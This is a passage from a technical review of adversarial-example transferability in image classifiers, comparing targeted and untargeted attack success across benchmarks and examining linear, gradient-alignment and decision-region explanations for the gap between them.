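Wang, Ge and colleagues report an average targeted success rate of 37.7% for OPS across all their networks and defences, compared with 23.6% for BSR and 23.8% for DeCoWA. The whole advantage over those two comes from the defended models, and OPS has none on the undefended ones. On the adversarially trained model, OPS supposedly produced the target class for 45.2% of images, while no other method in the targeted tables managed more than 0.3%. That would make its success rate there more than twice its rate on an undefended VGG-16. On a model protected by randomised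 smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, the figures are 36.3% for OPS and at most 0.4% for the other methods.

Even weak untargeted attacks cause a wrong label about 40% of the time on that adversarially trained model, and the benchmark's only formula for success counts any wrong label. The targeted OPS figures for the defended models most likely count every wrong label too, not just the target label. If so, they are not targeted success rates, and the 37.7% average is too high. The OPS figures for ordinary victim models look normal.

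#### The best attack for each goal

The best untargeted attack is not always the best targeted one. OPS has the highest untargeted success rate of the five methods above but only the fourth-highest targeted rate. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 30 transfer attacks for both goals. The strongest untargeted attack was SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, and the strongest targeted attack was a Bayesian method that draws many variants of the source model. These two were close to each other and well ahead of the other methods.

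The measured gap depends on whether the attacker uses the same method for both goals. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS has a gap of 73 points on the ordinary victims when it is used for both. If the attacker instead uses OPS for untargeted attacks and L2T for targeted ones, the gap is 19 points. The 73-point gap better reflects how much harder the targeted goal is for a given method, while the 19-point gap better reflects how much protection the difference gives a victim.

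### Equal steps and two budgets

Wang, Zheng and colleagues list 10 steps for both the untargeted and targeted attacks. They tested on 500 images that were classified correctly before the attack, so the victims' ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. The source was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the victims were three larger networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). The table gives averages over the three victims, again with the untargeted rate first. The second column shows how often the targeted attack worked on the source.

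| Attack | Target class on source, 16/255 | Victims, 16/255 | Victims, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 6.2% / 0.0% | 2.8% / 0.0% |
| FAP | 73.0% | 17.1% / 0.1% | 5.7% / 0.0% |
| P2FA | 64.4% | 30.2% / 0.7% | 5.5% / 0.0% |
| MEF | 61.8% | 49.4% / 1.6% | 8.6% / 0.0% |
| AWT | 13.6% | 50.2% / 0.0% | 8.1% / 0.0% |
| BFA | 27.0% | 51.4% / 0.6% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| OPS | 100.0% | 71.9% / 11.7% | 14.3% / 0.3% |

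Only OPS regularly produced the target class on models other than the source. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low targeted success rates to weak transfer, because many of the attacks still succeed on the source. That explanation holds for PGD and OPS, but not for AWT and BFA, which seldom produced the target class even on the source. Ten steps may be too few for them, or their loss functions may be poorly suited to targeted attacks.

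The gap remains large even when images that failed on the source model are excluded. The source model assigned the target class to 27% of the BFA images. At most 2.2% of those can have transferred to the average victim, far below BFA's untargeted rate of 51.4%. For MEF, the same calculation gives at most 2.6%.

Whether a smaller budget narrows the gap depends on how the gap is measured. For OPS, cutting the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 reduces the difference between the untargeted and targeted success rates from 60 percentage points to 14, but raises their ratio from about 6 to about 50. The ratio at 4/255 is very uncertain because the targeted rate of 0.3% represents just four images, all on ConvNeXt-B.

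Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend separate budgets of 4/255 for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted ones. At these budgets, OPS scores 14.3% and 11.7% respectively, so the unequal budgets almost completely hide the gap.

The two 2026 benchmarks report different absolute rates even where the method, budget and type of source model are the same. Untargeted OPS images fooled a Swin network 96.3% of the time in one and 67.2% in the other. For MEF the figures are 88.3% and 43.8%. Excluding the victims' errors on unmodified images would explain only part of the difference. The Swin networks may differ in size, and the ResNet-50s may have been trained differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that recent versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones. A gap computed from an untargeted rate in one paper and a targeted rate in another could therefore be badly wrong.

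### How much of the untargeted rate is image damage

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' concern about image damage is relevant to these figures. If a 16-level change often damaged an image enough to cause errors on any network, the gap at 16/255 would mostly be due to that damage.

The paper's main evidence is a comparison between two source models. PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time. Images made on a robust Swin-B with the same algorithm and budget fooled them 78.5% of the time. The paper concludes that untargeted success at 16/255 depends heavily on the source model and can overstate how far networks share adversarial directions.

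The results clearly depend on the source, but damage is only one possible reason. A robust source may also lead the attack towards features that many networks rely on, in which case the 78.5% would be genuine transfer. The 6.2% also counts against the simplest version of the damage explanation, since PGD had enough steps to push every colour value to its limit.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding random noise to their 100 photographs. Noise with a root-mean-square change of 23.6 levels caused errors 23% of the time on average, compared with 80% for adversarial images with changes of similar size. At 14.4 levels, closer to what a 16-level limit allows, noise caused errors only 9% of the time. The noisy images were never classified as the target class. At the larger size, this kind of damage might account for somewhat more than a quarter of the untargeted successes on those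 older networks, but that is much too little to explain the gap.

A smaller budget weakens genuine transfer as well as damage. For OPS, it cut untargeted success from 71.9% to 14.3%, but this does not show that most of that success had been damage. The targeted rate fell even more steeply in proportion, from 11.7% to 0.3%, and it should contain hardly any damage, because damage almost never produces one chosen label out of 1,000.

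It is still unclear whether structured changes do more damage than noise or PGD. OPS's changes may blur or cover parts of an object in ways that random noise does not. A better control would keep the structure of the change but break its connection with the picture, for instance by mirroring the change before adding it to the picture. If OPS caused only the sort of damage that PGD causes, subtracting that damage would lower the untargeted OPS rate from about 72% to about 66%, compared with a targeted rate of 12%. Damage would have to cause errors on 60% of the images to explain the entire gap.

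### The number of classes

All of these figures come from classifiers with 1,000 classes. The gap should be smaller with ten classes, if only because an untargeted attack would produce a randomly chosen target class far more often. Zheng and colleagues ran their 30 attacks in both untargeted and targeted form on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their paper summarises the ImageNet results, and the detailed CIFAR-10 figures are on an online leaderboard.

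Even a full set of CIFAR-10 results would not isolate the effect of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet's, and the networks and training data also differ. A cleaner test would be to train networks on the same ImageNet photographs with the 1,000 classes merged into 100 or 10 broader ones, then repeat both attacks. Merging the labels only when scoring would take less computation, but it would also change the task, because an attack that turned one breed of dog into another would no longer count as an untargeted success.

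### Victims that share the source's classifier

In the comparisons so far, the source and the victim were different classifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested defended systems that all used the same ordinary ResNet-50 and differed only in how they cleaned an image before classifying it. The cleaning methods ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. The attacker computed gradients through one fast diffusion cleaner and the shared ResNet-50, then tested the resulting images on the ResNet-50 with eight other cleaners and with none.

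At 16/255, the untargeted attack succeeded on every image in all nine tests. The targeted attack succeeded on 62.0% to 96.6% of images, with an average of 82.3%. The average gap is about 18 points, compared with 60 for OPS between different classifiers. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because the attacks differ, but the targeted attack clearly still worked on most images after a good deal of processing that the attacker had not seen.

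They survived because the attacker had planned for cleaning. The cleaned systems assigned the target class to at most 5.8% of the targeted PGD images made on the ResNet-50 alone, even though they used that same classifier. A targeted image can therefore fail because the victim processes the picture differently or because it classifies it differently. An attacker who knows roughly what processing to expect can overcome much of the first problem. The second arises when an image made on one classifier is used against another that was trained separately.

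## Mathematical explanations of the gap

Untargeted and targeted attacks both transfer perfectly between two networks that compute the same output for every input, even if their internal representations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) states this formally. A gap can therefore appear only when the networks compute different functions, and a mathematical explanation must show why the same difference between two networks reduces targeted transfer more than untargeted transfer.

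The simplest explanation treats both networks as linear near the image, and it fits several of the measurements above. Published theorems about transfer are more general, but most do little to explain the gap.

### Margins in a linear victim

The margin between the true class y and another class k is mₖ = z_y − zₖ, where zₖ is the victim model's logit for class k. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 margins falls below zero, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class's logit exceeds the other 999.

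Suppose each margin changes linearly near the image:

mₖ(x + δ) ≈ mₖ(x) + gₖ·δ

where gₖ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. The argument that produced the sign step for the loss works for a margin too. Within an l-infinity budget ε, the change that lowers mₖ most is −ε·sign(gₖ), and it lowers mₖ by ε‖gₖ‖₁. An attacker with white-box access can therefore close the margin with a budget of mₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁.

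Suppose a victim model gives a photograph logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 2 for "fire engine", and the best perturbation lowers either margin by 4 for each 1/255 of the l-infinity budget. The margin of 2 to "wolf" then closes at 0.5/255, and the margin of 8 to "fire engine" closes at 2/255. Both changes are too small to see, so the extra distance to the target hardly matters with white-box access.

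### How much of a sign step reaches the victim

An attacker without access to the victim does not know g, the gradient of the victim's margin. The attacker has h, the gradient of the same margin on the source, and takes the step −ε·sign(h). The victim's margin then changes by

−ε(g₁·sign(h₁) + g₂·sign(h₂) + … + gₙ·sign(hₙ))

Each term in the brackets equals |gᵢ| if the two gradients have the same sign at that colour value, and −|gᵢ| if they have opposite signs. Let p be the share of ‖g‖₁ that lies at colour values where the signs agree. The bracket is then p‖g‖₁ − (1 − p)‖g‖₁, so the victim's margin falls by

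ε(2p − 1)‖g‖₁

Since p weights each colour value by its effect on the victim, disagreement about values that barely affect the victim lowers p only slightly. If p = 1, the step works as well as a white-box attack. If p = 0.5, it does nothing, and below that it makes the victim more confident in the true label.

A transfer attack thus needs a perturbation 1/(2p − 1) times as large as a white-box attack does. For p = 0.52, that is 25 times as large. Closing the "wolf" margin then takes 12.5/255 instead of 0.5/255, which is within the limit of 16/255. Closing the "fire engine" margin takes 50/255 instead of 2/255, which exceeds the limit. The value 0.52 is only an illustration. Because it is the same for both classes, the gap in this example comes entirely from the target starting further away.

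The example also suggests why the gap might depend so much on the attack method. At 16/255, the attacker can close the "wolf" margin if p is at least 51.6% and the "fire engine" margin if p is at least 56.3%. Between these thresholds, only the untargeted attack works. A method that raises p by a few percentage points could therefore greatly increase the targeted success rate while barely changing the untargeted rate. This is roughly how L2T compared with BSR in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. At 4/255, the two thresholds rise to 56.3% and 75%.

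The target also has to beat the other wrong classes, so distance is not the only obstacle. Suppose the attacker steps towards "fire engine" on the source, and each level of budget changes the victim's logits by −0.10 for "dog", +0.08 for "wolf" and +0.06 for "fire engine". The margin between "dog" and "fire engine" closes at 0.16 per level, as it did above.

| Budget | dog | wolf | fire engine | Victim's label |
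|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | dog |
| 16/255 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 3.0 | wolf |
| 50/255 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | wolf |

The logit for the target class, "fire engine", reaches that of "dog" at a budget of 50/255, but the logit for "wolf" is already much higher and rising faster, so no budget would make this victim predict the target. As the budget grows, a linear victim eventually predicts the class whose logit rises fastest, and a step computed on another network may not raise the target's logit faster than those of all 999 other classes.

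Distance alone cannot explain why larger changes did not help Liu and colleagues' targeted attack, but competition from other wrong classes might.

### Where linearity fails

Some evidence suggests that the linear picture is a good guide to attacks on a single network. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to random subspaces, so the attacker could change pixel values only in certain combinations. For a two-class linear classifier under an l-infinity limit, theory predicts that the budget ε and the share of dimensions available affect success only through their product, so an attacker with half the dimensions needs twice the budget. Real image classifiers followed this rule closely.

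The approximation is less reliable for transfer attacks. With p = 0.52, the attacker moves 25 times as far from the original image as a white-box attacker would, and the gradient at the original image may describe the victim poorly at that distance. The figure of 50/255 is best read as a sign that the attack is out of reach, not as a prediction that it would work with that budget.

The agreement p can also change during an iterative attack. If both networks were linear, I-FGSM with enough steps would end at the same corner of the box as FGSM and transfer equally well. In Dong and colleagues' test it transferred worse than FGSM, which a fall in p from step to step would explain. The formula still holds approximately for each small step, but adding up the steps requires knowing how p varies.

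### Gradient alignment

The sign-agreement formula is the l-infinity version of a result by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They linearised the victim's loss and worked out how much it rises when the attacker follows the source's gradient. Under an l2 limit, the rise is

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ℓ‖₂

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the victim's loss and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. A white-box attack would raise the loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Under an l-infinity limit, 2p − 1 plays the same role. The two numbers are equal if the paired gradient entries look like draws from a joint bell curve centred on zero. In that case p = 0.52 corresponds to a cosine of 0.04, or an angle of nearly 88 degrees. Measured angles come in the next section.

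Demontis and colleagues name three factors that affect transfer:

- the size of the victim's gradient, which limits how much any attack can achieve;
- the alignment between the two gradients;
- the variance of the source's loss, meaning how much it would change if someone retrained the source on a fresh sample of the same kind of data.

They tested these ideas on several types of classifier. In one experiment, the classifiers distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, and the source and victim were each trained on a separate set of 5,900 images. Within each type, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Adversarial images transferred better when the source's gradients aligned more closely with the victim's, and when the source's loss was more stable.

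These experiments used only two labels, so they could not show a gap, but each factor suggests how one could arise with more classes. The changes that move an image toward "fire engine" might differ more between two networks than the changes that move it away from "dog". The loss for a particular target might also vary more between training runs than the loss for the true label. If so, the targeted attacker would more often end up at a point that works only on the source model.

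Gu and colleagues describe two metrics from Liang and colleagues that come closer to separating untargeted from targeted transfer. The first is the change a transferred attack causes in the victim's output, divided by the change a white-box attack would cause. The second measures how consistently the direction of the source's output change predicts the direction of the victim's. An untargeted attack needs a large change in almost any direction away from the true label, so a high score on the first metric may be enough, but a targeted attack also needs the change to be toward the target label.

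### How many directions two networks share

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many independent directions lead from an image to a wrong label, and how many of them also work on a second network. The more such directions each network has, the more likely the two networks are to share some.

Their counting argument is also linear. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and suppose the attacker needs to raise the loss by γ with a change of l2 length at most ε. A change that points straight along g raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. If this is more than enough, the attacker can turn away from g and still succeed. The largest number of mutually perpendicular changes that each raise the loss by γ is about

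(ε‖g‖₂ / γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of colour values. (The paper prints the ratio upside down at this step, but its lemma gives this result.)

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions on the source, of which 25 also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of only 15 directions on the source, of which 2 also fooled the victim.

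All of these attacks were untargeted, but the formula can be extended to targeted ones. The number of directions is inversely proportional to γ², so if a target class needs four times the increase that the nearest wrong class needs, and the gradient has the same length, the attacker has one sixteenth as many directions. An image with 44 untargeted directions would have two or three targeted ones. This extrapolation counts directions on the source model only and applies to an l2 limit. Tramèr and colleagues left the l-infinity version as an open problem.

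They also measured how far apart two networks' decision boundaries are. For MNIST networks, the source's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 along the source's adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from it. An attacker who went about 20% further than needed to fool the source would typically fool both. This is far less than the factor of 25 in the example above, so small digit classifiers evidently agree much more than the example assumes.

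Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial images do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, even though both classifiers are accurate and easy to fool. Any theorem that derives transfer must therefore assume something about how similar the two networks are, in addition to their accuracy and vulnerability.

### The TRS bounds

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, make that assumption explicit and prove bounds for both goals. They count a transfer when the source F and the victim G both label the original picture correctly and the attack succeeds on both. Their bounds use the following quantities:

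- α is the share of images on which the attack fails on the source.
- η_F and η_G are the two networks' error rates on ordinary images.
- S is the smallest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients, over all images and all labels.
- β limits how fast either network's gradient can change from one image to another. A linear network has β = 0.
- ε is the budget, measured as an l2 length.

The lower bound on the probability of transfer is

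(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − d_F(1 − α)] / (ε − d_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − d_G)] · √(2 − 2S)

Here d_F estimates the smallest change that any image needs on the source, and d_G estimates the largest change that any image needs on the victim. Both include a curvature allowance that depends on β. The published formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks differ in a few signs, but they become identical when the constants are written as these distances.

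Only the failure rate α and the distances d_F and d_G can produce a gap. The failure rate may be higher for targeted attacks, and the distances, which correspond to the margins in the linear example, may be longer when the attacker has to reach a particular class. The cosine S cannot contribute, because its definition takes the worst case over every label and so gives the same value for both goals.

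The bound is too loose to show any of this. Suppose the source and victim are the same network, the network makes no errors on ordinary images, and the attack never fails. The true transfer rate is then 100%. The cosine is 1, so the last term vanishes. But d_F is the smallest distance on this network and d_G is the largest, so the fraction is at least 1 and the lower bound is zero or negative. Yang and colleagues summarise the bound as C − k√(1 − S) and describe C as positive, but C is not positive in this case. For two different networks, the bound can be positive only if the hardest image on the victim needs less change than the easiest image on the source.

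The cosine term also weakens the theorem. It is larger than the quantity it is subtracted from unless S is above 0.5, which requires the two gradients to lie within 60 degrees of each other for every image and label. With a cosine of 0.04 and an attack that always works on the source, this term alone is at least 1.39, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative.

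#### The upper bound

The upper bound on the probability of transfer is

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε²)

where ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, B is the largest possible gradient length, and S′ is the largest cosine between their gradients. The formula is the same for both goals except for ℓ_min. For a targeted attack, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the target class on any original image. For an untargeted attack, it is the smallest loss for any wrong label. Over the same images, the second minimum includes more labels, so it cannot be larger.

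These upper bounds suggest a gap between untargeted and targeted transfer. Suppose both average losses are 0.1 and the terms subtracted from ℓ_min add up to 1. If the nearest wrong label has a loss of 2 and the target has a loss of 10, at most 20% of untargeted images and 2.2% of targeted images can transfer. But a smaller upper bound does not imply a lower transfer rate, and these bounds exist only for very small perturbation budgets.

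For two linear networks with perpendicular gradients, β = 0 and S′ = 0, and the upper bound applies only while εB is less than 0.59 ℓ_min. A white-box attack on a picture whose true label has almost no loss must close a difference of at least ℓ_min between two losses. Each loss can change by at most εB, so the attack needs εB to be at least 0.5 ℓ_min. The upper bound therefore stops applying at a budget 17% above the smallest one that could fool a single network on such a picture. In the example with p = 0.52, transfer needed 25 times the white-box budget.

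Both theorems assume an l2 ball, but this is a smaller problem. For a 224×224 image, the 16/255 l-infinity box fits inside an l2 ball of radius 24.3, so the theorems still hold with ε = 24.3, though their bounds are looser.

#### What the theorems get right

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that gradient similarity alone is not enough. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image together, on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with white-box PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. An ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients dissimilar had 0.0% accuracy under attack. A penalty on the size of the gradient at each training image raised this to 15.7%, and a penalty over the surrounding region raised it to 50.5%. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at an image and still have decision boundaries close to it if the gradients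 change direction quickly nearby. These figures measure the robustness of whole ensembles, not transfer between two networks.

A lemma in the same paper would rule out a large gap if attacks barely changed the overall distribution of images. Let ρ measure this change, from 0 when altered images are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones to 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. Two networks with error rates of at most η on ordinary images can disagree on a fraction of at most 2η + ρ of the altered images. If ρ were small, an accurate victim would nearly always give the same label as an accurate source, including when that label is the target class.

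This condition fails badly for Liu and colleagues' targeted images. Sources and victims disagreed on 98.4% of them, and η is zero for clean-correct images, so by the lemma ρ must be at least 0.984 on average. The distribution of targeted adversarial images therefore has almost no overlap with that of ordinary photographs, even though the images may look like ordinary photographs to people. Two networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee that they will agree on targeted images.

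### Theory since 2024

A proof of the gap would need a lower bound on untargeted transfer that exceeds an upper bound on targeted transfer, for the same networks and budget. None of the recent results discussed here provides such bounds, and several do not distinguish between targeted and untargeted attacks. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) refines the untargeted upper bound from *TRS* by giving each network its own smoothness and gradient size, and calls the targeted proof "analogous". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the victim's loss by the sum of the source's loss, a term for how sharply that loss changes near the adversarial image, and a term for the discrepancy between the two models, none of which depends on the attacker's goal.

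*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2025) proves a similar bound for images inside an l-infinity box. It treats only the untargeted case and says that the targeted one can be "trivially recovered" by replacing the loss. The formula does carry over, but its terms can take very different values for the two goals. The discrepancy between models could be much larger for the loss on a chosen target than for the loss on the true label, and a gap in transferability would have to come from that difference.

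This bound also gives no useful numerical limit, because one of its terms grows with the number of colour values in the image and shrinks slowly as source models are added. For a 224×224 colour image and ten source models, the term is at least about 54, while the bound is meant for a loss between 0 and 1. This assumes that the neighbourhood used to measure sharpness has an l2 radius equal to the l-infinity budget. Under the same assumption, getting the term below 1 would take about 26,000 source models. A larger neighbourhood makes the term smaller, but the bound must then use the worst image in that larger neighbourhood.

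*DRIFT* (2025) analyses a defence that passes images through different filters, and derives an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial image made against one filter also works against another. The bound is proportional to the l-infinity budget, the size of the gradient and the agreement between gradients, with a constant that depends on the loss margin. This constant should be smaller for a distant target than for the nearest wrong class, in line with the linear account, but the paper does not compare them.

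The most suggestive result comes from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, although they do not discuss targeted attacks. They consider a victim drawn at random from many possible networks, with output f, average output f̄ and true label y. For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + variance of f

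An untargeted attacker wants this loss to be large, so disagreement among the possible victim models helps. The algebra is the same when a target t replaces y, but a targeted attacker wants the loss to be small, so disagreement hurts. For example, if three victim models classify an altered image of a dog as a wolf, a fox and a coyote, an untargeted attack has succeeded on all three, but an attack aimed at "wolf" has succeeded on only one.

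This asymmetry between the goals is real and does not depend on the target being far away, but it is a limited explanation of the gap. The formula describes a loss, not a success rate, and Yao and colleagues state it for two labels, where there is no gap. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss. The variance might matter more with 1,000 classes.

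Yao and colleagues also prove that attacking more source models, and less interdependent ones, brings the attacker closer to the most transferable image within the budget. Their bound measures only the distance from the best possible result, not how good that result is. For a targeted attack, even the most transferable image might rarely work.

Jiang and colleagues are unusual in bounding targeted transfer directly. Their lower bound is

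1 − 2κ / γ²

or zero if this is negative. Here γ is the margin by which the target class leads on an idealised model, and κ limits how far real victims depart from that model on average. With κ = 0.1, a lead of 0.4 guarantees nothing, a lead of 0.5 guarantees a 20% success rate, and a lead of 0.8 guarantees 69%. Just getting the target into first place is therefore not enough, because it needs a lead large enough to survive the differences between networks. But T never exceeds U for the same images, so this is a lower bound on both rates and cannot separate them.

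Finally, some theory suggests that the gap would shrink if networks organised their features in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. The best attack from one class to another depends only on the angles between features. Two networks whose features differ by a rotation therefore share the best direction for every pair of classes, including the pair a targeted attacker would choose. In experiments, 98% of attacks transferred between networks with closely matching arrangements, 33% between partly matching ones and 5% between unrelated ones. Ordinary image classifiers may be closer to the unrelated networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found almost no similarity in which parts of an image ordinary classifiers are sensitive to, but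 consistent similarity among robust models.

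## Decision regions and the wrong labels networks give

The linear account of transfer depends on how closely two networks' gradients agree. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients for every pair of their five ImageNet networks, averaging over 100 photographs. It was highest for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, at 0.04, and lowest between GoogLeNet and the ResNets, at 0.01. These correspond to angles of 87.7 and 89.4 degrees, so the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

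The gradients of different networks are still slightly aligned, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, negative as often as positive, so an average over 100 photographs would be almost zero. By the linear formula, the measured cosines mean that a transferred change must be 25 to 100 times as large as a white-box one, so the most distant target classes are the first to become unreachable. The measured gradients are probably those of the loss for the true label. If so, they don't show whether gradients toward a chosen class are even less aligned between networks.

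The sensitivity maps of Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that newer ordinary networks are no more alike.

### Maps of the labels around one photograph

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to an image. To see what happens further away, Liu and colleagues mapped decision regions, which are sets of images that a network gives the same label. They started with a photograph of an anemone fish and chose two perpendicular directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one random. Each point on the map is the photograph plus some amount of each direction, coloured by the label the network gives it.

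Each of the five networks gave the correct label only in a central area, and the boundaries of the five areas lined up well. A change that takes the photograph out of VGG-16's area therefore tends to take it out of the others too, which is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed.

The networks' boundaries match better than expected from their gradients. With a cosine of 0.02 and similar margins and gradient sizes, the distance along VGG-16's gradient to its own boundary should be about one-fiftieth of the distance to another network's boundary. The networks apparently behave more alike farther from the image than very close to it. VGG-16's map also has a small hole, a patch of wrong labels inside the area for the true class. The other maps lack this hole, so images in it fool only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may be one reason very small changes seldom transfer.

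A larger step along the gradient does not always help an attack transfer. For one photograph, ResNet-152's label switched between wrong and correct several times as the step along VGG-16's gradient grew. For each of the 100 photographs, some step fooled both networks, but the hardest photograph needed a root-mean-square change of about 81 levels, far above any usual limit.

The same map is much less favorable for targeted attacks because it contains so few labels. Across the whole plane, ResNet-50 gave 9 different labels, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gave 10, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet gave 21. At least 979 of the 1,000 classes were missing from each network's map, and no attack confined to that plane could have reached them. This helps explain why one-step targeted attacks fail even on the source model. It is weaker evidence about iterative attacks, which change direction at every step and leave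 the plane. The evidence is also limited because neither of the plane's two directions was chosen to lead to a target class.

A second map did include such a direction, running from the photograph to a targeted adversarial image that Liu and colleagues had built using every network except ResNet-101. The regions labelled as the target lined up well on the four networks used in the attack, as expected, since the attack had used the gradients of all four. ResNet-101 also had a target region with nearly the same centre, but it was much smaller.

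These maps suggest a geometric reason for the gap. An untargeted attack has to move the image out of a region that the networks largely share, and it can usually move the image further without failing. A targeted attack has to move the image into a region that may be small on the victim, so it can fail by moving the image too far or not far enough. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that larger changes helped their untargeted attack but not their targeted one.

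This evidence is thin, however, because it comes from maps of one photograph that each show only two dimensions. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) drew similar maps for several small CIFAR-10 pictures in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They too found areas where two networks gave the same wrong label, but in other areas the wrong labels differed, even between two versions of one network 20 passes through the training data apart.

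### Errors on neighbouring classes

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong labels victims give. They started with 19,025 photographs that all seven of their networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, labelled correctly. They attacked these photographs with l-infinity PGD, at a high limit of 38 levels, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the l2 length of the change small. The attacks produced 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a victim.

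For 71.1% of these images, the wrong label was already among the victim's top five classes for the unaltered photograph. The true class ranked first, so these errors went to the four classes ranked second to fifth for each image, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The second and third classes received 59.6% of all errors. If errors had been spread evenly across the wrong labels, four labels would have received 0.4%.

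Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's class hierarchy, which groups classes by meaning, to check how often the wrong label came from the same group as the true one. The last column shows how often this would happen if errors were spread evenly.

| Group of the true class | Classes in group | Errors within the group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
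| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

An attacker who needed a dog picture to be classified as something other than a canine would have succeeded with only 15.4% of the canine images that counted as transferred. For mechanisms, which look like an exception, 63.8% of errors still fell on the victim's top five classes. Presumably the hierarchy groups mechanisms by function, while networks misclassify them as things that look similar or appear in similar scenes.

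Some images counted as untargeted successes may be failed targeted attacks. The paper's attack formulas aim at a selected class, and an image counts as untargeted transfer if the victim model assigns it neither that class nor the true one. For example, an image aimed at "fire engine" that the victim labels "wolf" would count.

The design also favours neighbouring classes. Ozbulak and colleagues checked after every step whether an image had begun to fool the networks, so they recorded many errors soon after the image crossed a boundary. Most transfer attacks instead run for a fixed number of steps and use much of the allowed perturbation. Liu and colleagues ran their untargeted attack on VGG-16 this way, and the most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle" on four of their five networks, with 8% to 15% of images, and "prayer rug" on GoogLeNet. These labels seem to reflect the added pattern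 more than any resemblance to the original object. The figure of 71.1% may therefore be too high for attacks that push an image well past the boundary.

### When two networks make the same mistake

If victims mostly gave the same wrong label as the source, an attacker could get targeted transfer by choosing the label that the source reaches most easily. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on untargeted images made on VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair. The two networks gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of these images, depending on the pair. Popular labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" explain little of this agreement. If VGG-16 gives that label to 15% of images and ResNet-50 independently gives it to 12%, they will agree on it less than 2% of the time, but these two networks agreed on 23% of their shared errors.

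Together with the transfer rates, these figures split the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer into two parts. On average, the other four networks mislabelled 85% of the untargeted images made on VGG-16 and gave 16% the same wrong label as VGG-16. When Liu and colleagues instead aimed VGG-16's images at hand-picked, distant classes, the success rate was only 1.5%.

Agreement rose about elevenfold when the source model determined the wrong label, but most of the gap in percentage points remained. Victim models often gave a different wrong label, even when the source model reached its label easily. The comparison used 100 photographs and a single source model, and the untargeted and targeted attacks used different loss functions.

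Waseda and colleagues studied such disagreements on three ten-class datasets, using attacks with an l2 limit. They considered only images that both networks labelled correctly before the attack and that the source mislabelled after it. The victim could give the true label, the same wrong label as the source (a "same mistake") or another wrong label (a "different mistake").

Most errors were same mistakes. Victims that made more errors also made more same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99, partly because same mistakes are a subset of all errors. On the STL-10 dataset, about 20% of images from a one-step targeted attack led to different mistakes even between networks with the same architecture and initial weights. On CIFAR-10, larger changes to the images produced more same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

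Agreement was much lower with more classes. Waseda and colleagues tested classifiers that distinguish 100 variants of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737-700. When targeted images made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, the two networks gave the same wrong label only 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Untargeted images led to the same mistake far more often. In Liu and colleagues' data, networks also agreed more on the wrong label when the images were untargeted.

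### Non-robust features

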